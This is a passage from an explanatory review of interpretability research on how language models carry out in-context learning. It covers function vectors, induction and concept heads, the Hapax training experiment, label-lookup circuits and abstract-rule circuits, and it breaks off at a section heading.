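Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. At the last position, these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations. When the researchers added the country–capital vector to prompts that contained only a country, GPT-J named the right capital 83.2% of the time. The vector also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it continued with Amsterdam.

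These are the averages over six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The researchers counted only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector works as well as the demonstrations. The vector gets much closer to 100% when the prompt still has demonstrations, even wrong ones. The method for scoring heads probably explains this, because it favours heads that restore what shuffling destroys. A shuffled prompt still shows that the inputs are countries, the outputs are capitals and an arrow separates them, so the vector may lack some of that information.

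A function vector could also be little more than a push towards likely answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded the country–capital vector directly into tokens, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built artificial vectors that matched only the top 100 decoded words:

| Task | Function vector | Vector built from its top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
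| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% |

For most tasks, then, the vector contains more than its most likely output words. The country-to-capital task is the exception, perhaps because making capital cities more likely in general is nearly enough to produce "Tokyo" when the prompt already mentions Japan.

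An alternative to the patching search in steps 2 to 4 is to pick the heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual output. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does this and also gets function vectors from the heads it picks.

### What transfer rules out

Copying can't explain why the bare prompts work. They have no demonstrations, so an induction head has no earlier example to copy from, and "Tokyo" appears nowhere in the prompt. The vector can't just carry the answer either, because the same vector has to produce "Tokyo" after "Japan" and "Lima" after "Peru". It also loses most of its effect when researchers add it in a late layer, which suggests that the layers between the insertion point and the output have to turn it into an answer.

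The dummy query is further evidence against pattern matching. A pattern matcher has to compare the demonstrations with the query, but the task vector exists before the model processes the real query. The matching account could still be right only if the vector stored each demonstration separately for later comparison.

But transfer doesn't show that the model has learned anything new. GPT-J had already learned in pretraining that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, so the vector only had to indicate that the task was to name the capital. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which let one part of the program call a function defined elsewhere. They say the vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" rather than performing the task itself, which is what task recognition predicts.

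Evidence of learning would require a vector extracted from prompts whose mapping exists nowhere else, such as the made-up operation ☆. Studies usually use capitals, plurals, translations and antonyms, which a model could have learned in training. The vectors in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) are closer to such evidence, since they encode abstract patterns and raised Gemma 2 2B's score on ABA sequences without examples from 1% to 86%. But the training data will have included many ABA sequences.

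Vectors for known tasks can sometimes combine into a new one. Todd and colleagues took three tasks that start from a list of countries: copy the first, copy the last, and name the capital of the first. They computed

$$v_{\text{capital of last}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{capital of first}} - v_{\text{copy first}}$$

With this vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time on prompts without examples. Its accuracy was 32% with ten ordinary demonstrations of the combined task, and 15% with a function vector taken from those demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from demonstrations.

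### How the examples add up

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show what each demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took the vector from one prompt at a time, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To isolate demonstration *i*, they let the last position attend only to that demonstration and the query, and called the resulting vector $v_i$. They then tested whether the vector for the whole prompt is a weighted sum:

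$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and an average $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the sum accounts for) of at least 0.875. Vectors for the same task probably resemble each other, which makes a good fit easier, though the researchers checked it against a null model. Inserting the reconstructed vector into prompts without examples also recovered most of the original vector's effect.

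Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For the past tense, "put → put" would be ambiguous because it also fits the rule "copy the word", while "walk → walked" fits only the past tense. In one experiment, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. These three received 61% of the attention that the function vector heads gave to demonstrations. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, that fell to 32%, which is about an even share. So the model can use earlier demonstrations to identify which ones are informative.

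Replacing the demonstrations changed which ones the heads attended to most, while replacing the query mostly changed their total attention to the demonstrations. The exception was capitalisation tasks, where the query mattered more. These heads attend most to the demonstrations that identify the task, whereas under pattern matching they would attend most to those that resemble the query.

That fits task recognition well, because an ambiguous demonstration provides little evidence about which known task the prompt shows. It would also fit a model working out a new rule. The tasks were again simple and familiar, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

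### Function vector heads against induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, directly compared induction heads with function vector heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, measured on repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, calculated with the formula above. They then selected the top 2% of heads on each score.

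In seven models, no induction heads were also function vector heads, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. But function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function vector score. Removing heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some that contribute to function vectors.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads of one kind but kept any that ranked in the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model,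 removing either kind had about the same effect.

The result was the opposite for the token-loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier work therefore comes from using different measures.

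The comparison favours function vector heads, however, because the researchers chose them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Heads that improve few-shot answers on some tasks are likely to do so on similar ones. An induction head that helps a lot with few-shot tasks will also tend to get a high function vector score, so the sparing rule will tend to protect it. The experiment shows that the unprotected induction heads hardly matter, but it doesn't show that matching is unimportant in the protected heads.

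Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that pattern matching by induction heads may be important for in-context learning in Llama-3-8B. They exempted no heads when choosing which to disable, and blocking only the matching attention of the top 1% of induction heads reduced performance nearly as much as removing those heads.

How much a model relies on induction heads and on function vector heads also depends on its architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that started with few layers and duplicated them during training, and another that applies some of its layers twice. Both alternatives relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the ordinary model did, though function vector heads remained important.

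Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function vector heads through eight checkpoints of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so function vector heads can't explain why it started to rise.

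The researchers conjecture that induction might be an early, simpler mechanism that the model replaces with a more effective one. Or a function vector head might combine induction with another mechanism, so that its induction score falls as it uses the other mechanism more. They lean towards the first explanation because removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour still greatly reduces performance. But it doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

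### Training a model without rewarding copying

Observing that some heads change their role doesn't show that the earlier role was necessary. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* by training two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 40 billion tokens. One was trained normally. For the other, called Hapax, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the context. Hapax could still see these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

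Hapax was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. On extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, the two models had a statistically significant difference on 24 tasks, and Hapax did worse on 23 of them. Accuracy at picking the first of five words fell from 95.6% to 17.1%.

Hapax did better than the ordinary model on 13 of the 21 abstractive tasks, where the model has to produce the answer itself, that showed a significant difference. It named capitals 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and formed the past tense 78.8% of the time, versus 54.6%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that these abilities depend less on induction heads during training than researchers had thought.

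Hapax did worse on the other eight, in some cases far worse. The table shows all eight, followed by two of its successes. The last two columns come from a control in which the researchers kept the right answer out of the five demonstrations.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 35.4% |
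| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Person to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Person to occupation | 18.3% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 18.4% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| Capitalise second letter | 12.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Capitalise last letter | 9.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Capitalise full word | 79.1% | 62.2% | 79.1% | 62.2% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
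| Present to past | 54.6% | 78.8% | 54.6% | 78.8% |

Most of the tasks that collapsed have few possible answers, so the right one has usually already appeared in the prompt. With two equally common sentiment labels, five demonstrations include the right label 97% of the time. These tasks count as abstractive, but a model can often do them by repeating a label from the prompt. When the researchers kept the answer out of the prompt, the ordinary model's advantage disappeared on all but one of the eight, and Hapax did better on 24 of the 25 abstractive tasks where the two models differed significantly.

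The control that excludes the correct label from the prompt is hard to interpret for sentiment tasks, because all five demonstrations then have the label that is wrong for the test review. It therefore tests how a model responds to misleading repetition. The ordinary model repeats the label and scores 2.8%, while any model that avoids repetition has an advantage, whether or not it understands the review.

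Hapax probably avoids repetition, and not only because it lacked practice at copying. The masking rule excludes from the loss any token that has followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. Such a repeat is therefore never the correct prediction where the loss is counted, so training rewards the model for giving repeats a low probability. Two of the paper's findings fit this. Hapax got worse at repeating natural text as training went on, and six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

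In a few-shot prompt, every label follows the same separator. Once "positive" has followed it, a model with this habit will avoid outputting "positive" there again. This could explain why Hapax scored 15.8% on sentiment, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The habit could also explain some of Hapax's successes, because a model asked to name a capital would benefit from avoiding those already in the prompt. Counting how many of the ordinary model's errors were repeats of earlier answers could help test this.

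Repeated answers can't explain Hapax's lower accuracy at capitalising a full word, because each model scored the same with and without the control. Ordinary copying may help on this task, since the answer is nearly a copy of the query.

The tasks on which Hapax's performance collapsed matter because many studies of in-context learning test the same thing, classification with a few labels. Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads stopped a model from giving valid labels, and Hapax's results are consistent with that. Hapax succeeds mostly on tasks like capitals and plurals, where the model needs to recall something it already knows. These successes show that recall can develop without strong copying, but they provide little evidence about learning a new mapping from the prompt.

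Hapax also still had some induction heads. Its top ten averaged a score of 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model, and one scored close to 100%. Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also masked near-duplicates, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the training loss. The resulting model was 89% worse than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens and did worse on 18 of 24 abstractive tasks, though translation improved. With so much of the training signal gone, it's hard to tell how much of this damage came from the loss of induction.

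The experiment clearly supports Yin and Steinhardt's point that token-loss difference and task performance don't measure the same thing. Hapax's token-loss difference turned negative even though it beat the ordinary model on capitals and plurals. When the researchers used only tokens that copying couldn't predict, Hapax's was slightly higher than the ordinary model's.

### Copying words and copying meanings

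In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words, in addition to the induction heads that copy single tokens.

To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words that a tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "w-ax-wing". They ran a model on a prompt that was about to repeat such a word, saved one head's output, and patched it into a prompt where the word hadn't appeared before. A head that copies one token at a time should help to predict "w". If it also helps to predict the next piece, "ax", it is probably carrying the entire word. The heads that did this tended to attend to the last piece of the earlier word, while ordinary induction heads attended to the first. The two groups overlapped little in each of the four models tested, which had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

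The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the beginning of a matching list that repeated or changed each word. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Largely unaffected | Gets worse |

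Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it would normally have copied exactly when 32 of its token heads were removed. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. For example, when Llama 3 8B was given a Python loop to copy, it rewrote the loop as a one-line list comprehension. Removing the token heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B.

Concept heads retrieve a word's meaning, and other heads determine what the model does with it. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for the word "child" and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model answered with the Chinese for "child". When they patched the function vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

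Pattern matching and a representation of the task can therefore both contribute to one answer. In a translation prompt, concept heads find the right word by a looser form of pattern matching, and function vector heads supply the target language. The two groups overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function vector head.

### Where a single vector falls short

These methods work better in some models than in others. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function vector scores in Llama 2 7B and Pythia 70M, and adding the vector didn't restore most of Pythia 2.8B's accuracy. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors didn't transfer at all in Gemma 3 models. Where vectors did transfer, they worked almost only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon before each answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context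 Learning* (2025) reports that in small transformers trained from scratch, task vectors formed only with suitable prompt formats and enough capacity, and even then they were noisy. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies some heads in three Pythia models that respond to the demonstration labels but work against the correct answer.

There may also be a limit to what one vector can represent. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, made by blending the real ones. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention, which predict the output for an input *x* from the demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ as a sum proportional to

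$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). With both demonstrations, the formula gives the right answer for either input. Averaging them gives a single demonstration, (½, ½) → (½, ½), and the formula then predicts (¼, ¼) for both inputs. Predictions from a single demonstration all point in the same direction, so one demonstration can't represent a swap. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on one-to-one mappings of this kind, and confirmed this in real language models. Inserting several vectors instead of one improved results on a range of tasks.

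Taken literally, the same argument seems to rule out the task of mapping countries to capitals, because "Japan" and "Peru" need different answers. Real models can presumably do this task because the capitals are stored in their later layers, which the linear model doesn't have. If so, a single vector would be enough to retrieve a stored mapping but not to encode a new one.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found another limit in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. With vectors, the models found the negating word in a sentence with about 80–90% accuracy, but their accuracy was only 0–50% when they had to identify the part of the sentence that the word negates (in "I do not call customer service often", everything after "not"). The researchers tested only sentences that the models had handled correctly with ten demonstrations in the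 prompt, so the models must have been using something from the demonstrations that neither kind of vector captured.

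## What step-by-step mechanisms have been traced inside models?

A function vector shows that a model can compress a task, but not how the model computes the vector or what later layers do with it. Researchers have traced more of these steps for a few kinds of prompt, in most detail for prompts like the foo/bar one.

### A lookup by class

Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B label sentences after up to twelve demonstrations. Their account has five steps (the numbers of heads are for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152):

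1. In early layers, sixteen heads detect whether any label has appeared more than once.
2. In the middle layers, about twenty heads read each demonstration's sentence and write its class, such as "good news", into the residual stream at the label that follows.
3. At the final arrow, other heads write the class of the query.
4. In the upper layers, about ninety "readers" look for labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy them. They do this mainly when some label has repeated.
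5. About two dozen "brakes" lower the score of the label that the model saw last.

The position of each label therefore stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. The model uses the class as a key to find the position, then copies the label as the value.

To test this, Gao and Gao built twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one place, and patched activations from one twin into the other. They measured how much this changed the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

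In one kind of twin, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout. In another, they left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. The table shows how each change affected the margin in Qwen, and how much of the effect they could reproduce by patching only the keys or only the values of the eight sharpest readers:

| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Keys only | Values only |
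|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the same class | +0.08 | Within ±0.06 | Within ±0.06 |

The label has its effect through the values and the sentence through the keys. In the last row, which is the most informative for the dispute over pattern matching, replacing the sentence with one that had different words but the same class made almost no difference, so the readers aren't matching on words.

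Gao and Gao found that patching the keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduced the full effect of exchanging the labels. They acknowledge that this would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only in their labels. The better evidence is that patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect.

The evidence for the second step is also uneven. Replacing a sentence had a much smaller effect in the other two models, 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. In Qwen, removing six of the heads that supposedly write the class did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The class clearly reaches the label, but which heads carry it there is less certain.

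### A worked example

Attention weights always add up to one, so a reader with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. These heads attend to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose that *n* of the *N* labels match the query's class. If a matching label scores *L*, any other label scores 0, the sink scores *S*, and the remaining positions add *r* to the total, then the share of attention on the matching labels is

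$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

Here is what one reader might do at the end of the foo/bar prompt, whose query is "The train was early for once". The scores are invented, with *L* = 2 and *r* = 1. The sink's score is 1 when the repeat signal is present and 4 when it is missing.

| Position | Stored class | Label | Attention with the signal | Attention without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
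| After "The train was late again" | Bad news | bar | 5% | 1% |
| After "My sister got the job" | Good news | foo | 36% | 10% |
| After "The cake came out perfectly" | Good news | foo | 36% | 10% |
| After "Somebody scratched my car" | Bad news | bar | 5% | 1% |
| Sink | None | None | 13% | 75% |
| Everything else | None | None | 5% | 1% |

The sentence about the late train shares the most words with the query, but the reader gives little attention to its label because the class is wrong. If ten such readers each add 0.3 nats times the difference between their attention to "foo" and to "bar", the total is 1.9 nats, which makes "foo" 6.5 times as likely as "bar". Without the repeat signal, the total is 0.5 nats and "foo" is only 1.7 times as likely.

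The formula describes reader heads in real models fairly well. Gao and Gao fitted its constants separately for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The fitted formula then predicted the attention on matching labels to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also worked on prompts with only one demonstration per class.

### The repeat signal and the brakes

The model gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. This would be odd for a model that infers a rule, since one example of good news and one of bad news are enough to answer. Needing more examples makes more sense as a safeguard, because most ordinary text contains no demonstrations and a model that always copied an earlier label would usually be wrong.

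Gao and Gao tested that explanation by training small transformers, with 3.4 million parameters, on an artificial version of the task. When copying a label was always correct, the models learned the lookup but did not develop a repeat signal. When the correct label could be predicted only if labels repeated, all four models that learned the task also developed the signal.

In Qwen, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Other parts of this step are less certain. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeats cut the signal's difference between prompts with and without repeats by only about half, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. In SmolLM3, removing the corresponding heads raised the margin. Llama's safeguard is much weaker than Qwen's, since Llama gave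 one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

The brakes counteract the bias towards recent labels that *Calibrate Before Use* found in GPT-3. Reader heads attend more to later labels, and without the brakes Qwen was biased towards whichever label came last. Removing 24 brakes nearly tripled its average margin for the right answer, raising it by 1.39 nats, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. The brakes therefore lower the model's average confidence in the right answer but make it less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

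### How much of the answer the circuit explains

No single reader matters much. Removing the most important one in Qwen lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. To measure how much of the effect passes through these twenty, Gao and Gao copied the readers' outputs at the final position from a twin prompt in which a sentence had changed class. This reproduced about 60% of the change's effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

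In a stricter test, they kept only the identified heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from a different prompt. Qwen kept about 60% of its margin with 79 heads. With 189, it did better than the intact model, because many of the excluded heads reduce the margin. But they replaced outputs only at the final position and left the model intact at every other position, so the test shows that the identified heads can read the stored labels and classes, not that they are enough to store them.

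Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed:

- The attention formula didn't extend to prompts with eighteen demonstrations. They had set a limit of 0.07 for the median error, and it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama.
- They expected fine-tuning on longer prompts to strengthen the brakes. The brakes stayed the same, and the model came to depend about three times as much on the readers.
- Removing the seven heads that contribute most directly to the answer should have lowered the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

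The formula's failure suggests a limit on what extra demonstrations can do. Each reader seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels. One reader in Qwen gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the additional labels mostly took attention from the other matching labels.

### Reversed labels again

The circuit also helps to explain why larger models are more likely to follow reversed labels. When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the margin combines what the demonstrations show with what the words mean. Reversing the labels changes the sign of only the second part. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with ordinary labels and 0.35 with reversed ones. Half the sum of the two, 2.87, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows the words.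 Gao and Gao did this calculation for four sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | Follows the demonstrations | Follows the words | Margin with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster, so the balance between existing mechanisms shifts. Larger models don't need a new mechanism to follow reversed labels, because even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a repeat signal. This is direct evidence only for one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters, but it fits the gradual changes in behaviour that other researchers have seen.

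### An earlier version of the circuit

Cho, Kato and colleagues had already proposed a similar lookup in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024). In their version, the model first summarises each text at the token (usually a colon) just before its label. It then merges the summary into the label, finds the labels whose summaries resemble the query's, and copies those labels. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on standard classification datasets.

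They tested each step by blocking attention between the relevant positions. Llama 3 8B got 68.6% of answers right with four demonstrations, and its accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy | Change with random connections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| From the query's text to the final token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
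| From the token before each label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| From the labels to the final token | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| No demonstrations at all | −17.9 | Not applicable |

The merging step seems surprisingly dispensable. Gao and Gao's results suggest that this is because the heads that write the class attend directly from the label to the words of the sentence. Blocking attention to the colon would leave that route open.

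Even when the final token was blocked from attending to the labels, the model did about 8 points better than with no demonstrations. Cho and colleagues attribute this to other routes that run in parallel. They also found that earlier demonstrations help the model encode later texts, including the query. Their labels were mostly ordinary words, so a model with a better encoding of the query could often choose the right label without looking it up in the demonstrations. Gao and Gao's invented labels rule out that shortcut, so their prompts are a cleaner test of the lookup.

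### Matching, but on something computed

Gao and Gao's lookup is pattern matching by the definitions used so far. But the readers compare classes that the model has computed from whole sentences, so the lookup is much more flexible than matching on words.

The lookup can use only classes that the model already computes. Gao and Gao tried rules based on the third letter of a word, on digits and on parity (odd or even). The models didn't represent these properties in a form that the readers could use, and didn't learn to apply the rules however many demonstrations they saw. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the prompt's internal representations by hand, accuracy on parity rose from 50% (chance) to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use the class once it was there. A model that extracted a procedure from the demonstrations could have worked out a rule such as "look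 at the third letter".

The circuit doesn't fully explain how the model picks out the property that determines the label, since the foo/bar sentences also differ in topic, length and grammar. It may not need to pick one out, because heads that match on an irrelevant property would find "foo" about as often as "bar", so their effects would roughly cancel, while heads that match on good and bad news would all favour the same label. This is a conjecture, but it fits Cho and colleagues' finding that more than half of the heads that attend to the labels don't clearly favour the correct one.

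### Abstract patterns

A lookup among the demonstrations can't solve every simple prompt. Consider this one:

```
lamp fork lamp
snow king snow
desk rope
```

The third word of each line repeats the first, a rule researchers call ABA, so the next word should be "desk". Under the rule ABB, where the third word repeats the second, the answer would be "rope". Copying the answer from an earlier line gives "lamp" or "snow", which are wrong under both rules. An ordinary induction head can't find the answer either, because "rope" hasn't appeared before.

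Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such prompts in Llama 3 70B. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who looked for recognition and learning heads.) The model was right 95% of the time after two demonstrations made of random tokens. They propose three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Abstraction.** At the second "lamp", a head in an early layer attends to the first "lamp". It passes on where that word stands in the line, not which word it is, so the position now holds something like "same as the first".
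2. **Induction.** At the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers attend to the last words of the earlier lines and bring forward "same as the first".
3. **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers use this to find the first word of the unfinished line, "desk", and copy it.

Their patching experiment is well designed. It uses pairs of prompts like these, shown with one demonstration each:

| Rule | Demonstration | Unfinished line | Answer |
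|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp fork lamp | desk rope | desk |
| ABB | fork lamp lamp | rope desk | desk |

The demonstrations end in the same word and the prompts have the same answer, but the rules differ. If an activation from the ABB prompt carries the rule, then moving it into the ABA prompt should favour "rope". Neither prompt has that answer on its own, so the effect can't come from moving the answer itself. Patching had this effect in early layers at the last word of each demonstration, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as expected from the first two stages. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and exchanged the words of the unfinished line. The effect then appeared in later layers.

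Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer down to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. This comparison favors a large difference because it used heads picked for having the least effect, and random heads would have been fairer.

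The heads in the induction stage are mostly not ordinary induction heads. The correlation between induction-stage scores and ordinary induction head scores was only 0.13. Induction-stage scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function vector scores, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads in the induction stage and the heads that produce function vectors are essentially the same. But a high correlation isn't surprising, because they calculated both of these scores on ABA and ABB prompts and from effects at the same position. The outputs of the first two stages also still contain some information about the particular words, so "same as the first" only approximates what the heads pass on.

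### The same circuit with fewer examples

Melissa Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* examines how this circuit changes as the number of demonstrations grows. Smaller models are useful for this because they need more examples. Gemma 2 2B completed ABA prompts correctly 17% of the time after one demonstration and 99% after ten.

Mostly the same heads carried the rule throughout, but their effects grew by up to eight times. When Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with one, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. Copying them into prompts with no demonstrations raised it from 1% to 56%. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first when the copied outputs came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt.

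Wessel then tested how function vectors fit into the circuit. She added them to prompts without demonstrations and removed one stage of the circuit at a time:

| Condition, no demonstrations | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 1% |

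The function vector can mostly replace the induction stage, but it's nearly useless without the retrieval heads. So, at least on this task, the vector supplies the rule, and later heads apply it to the words in the prompt.

However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. With the vector at its natural size, accuracy was only 2%. The experiment shows that the retrieval heads can respond to a signal in this direction, but a vector of natural size doesn't replace ten demonstrations.

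The circuit seems more like a procedure than the label lookup does. It extracts a relation from the demonstrations and applies it to new words, and different demonstrations lead it to apply a different relation. But the researchers mainly tested two relations, both common in ordinary text. Wessel argues that the demonstrations provide input to a computation already in the weights rather than specifying a new one. On that reading, the model uses the demonstrations to select which of its existing procedures to run.

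Another task requires more than copying: the prompt turns "a b c" into "a b d", so the model has to move the last letter forward in the alphabet. In Gemma, the most important induction head and retrieval head were the same as for ABA and ABB, but different heads dominated the abstraction stage. The later stages may therefore be reusable across several kinds of relation.

### Algebra with changing symbols

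Pretrained models always bring some knowledge to a prompt, which makes it hard to isolate what they take from it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on symbols whose meaning changes with every sequence. (Eric Todd also led the work on function vectors.)

Their problems come from finite groups, which are sets of elements with an operation that combines any two elements into one and obeys certain laws. Arithmetic on a clock is an example. If a clock has only the hours 0, 1 and 2, then 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 1. Each training sequence replaces the elements with random letters and lists facts about them:

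```
pk = k, kk = m, mk = p, mp = m, mm =
```

Here *p*, *k* and *m* stand for 0, 1 and 2, so the answer is *k*. In the next sequence, *k* could stand for 0 or belong to a different group. The main model has four layers and was trained on sequences of 200 facts from groups with up to ten elements.

Apart from copying a fact that has already appeared, the researchers found three strategies:

- **Commutative copying.** To answer *km*, the model copies the answer to *mk*. This works in groups where the order doesn't matter.
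- **Identity recognition.** The fact *pk* = *k* shows that *p* leaves other elements unchanged, so combining *p* with any other letter gives that letter.
- **Cancellation.** Combining *m* with different letters must give different results. Since *mk* = *p* and *mp* = *m*, the answer to *mm* can't be *p* or *m*. The only letter left in the group is *k*.

To find *mm*, the model uses the most similar facts, *mk* = *p* and *mp* = *m*, to rule out *p* and *m* as answers. This mechanism, cancellation, is close to the opposite of pattern matching, which would reuse one of those answers.

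### How the model carries out these strategies

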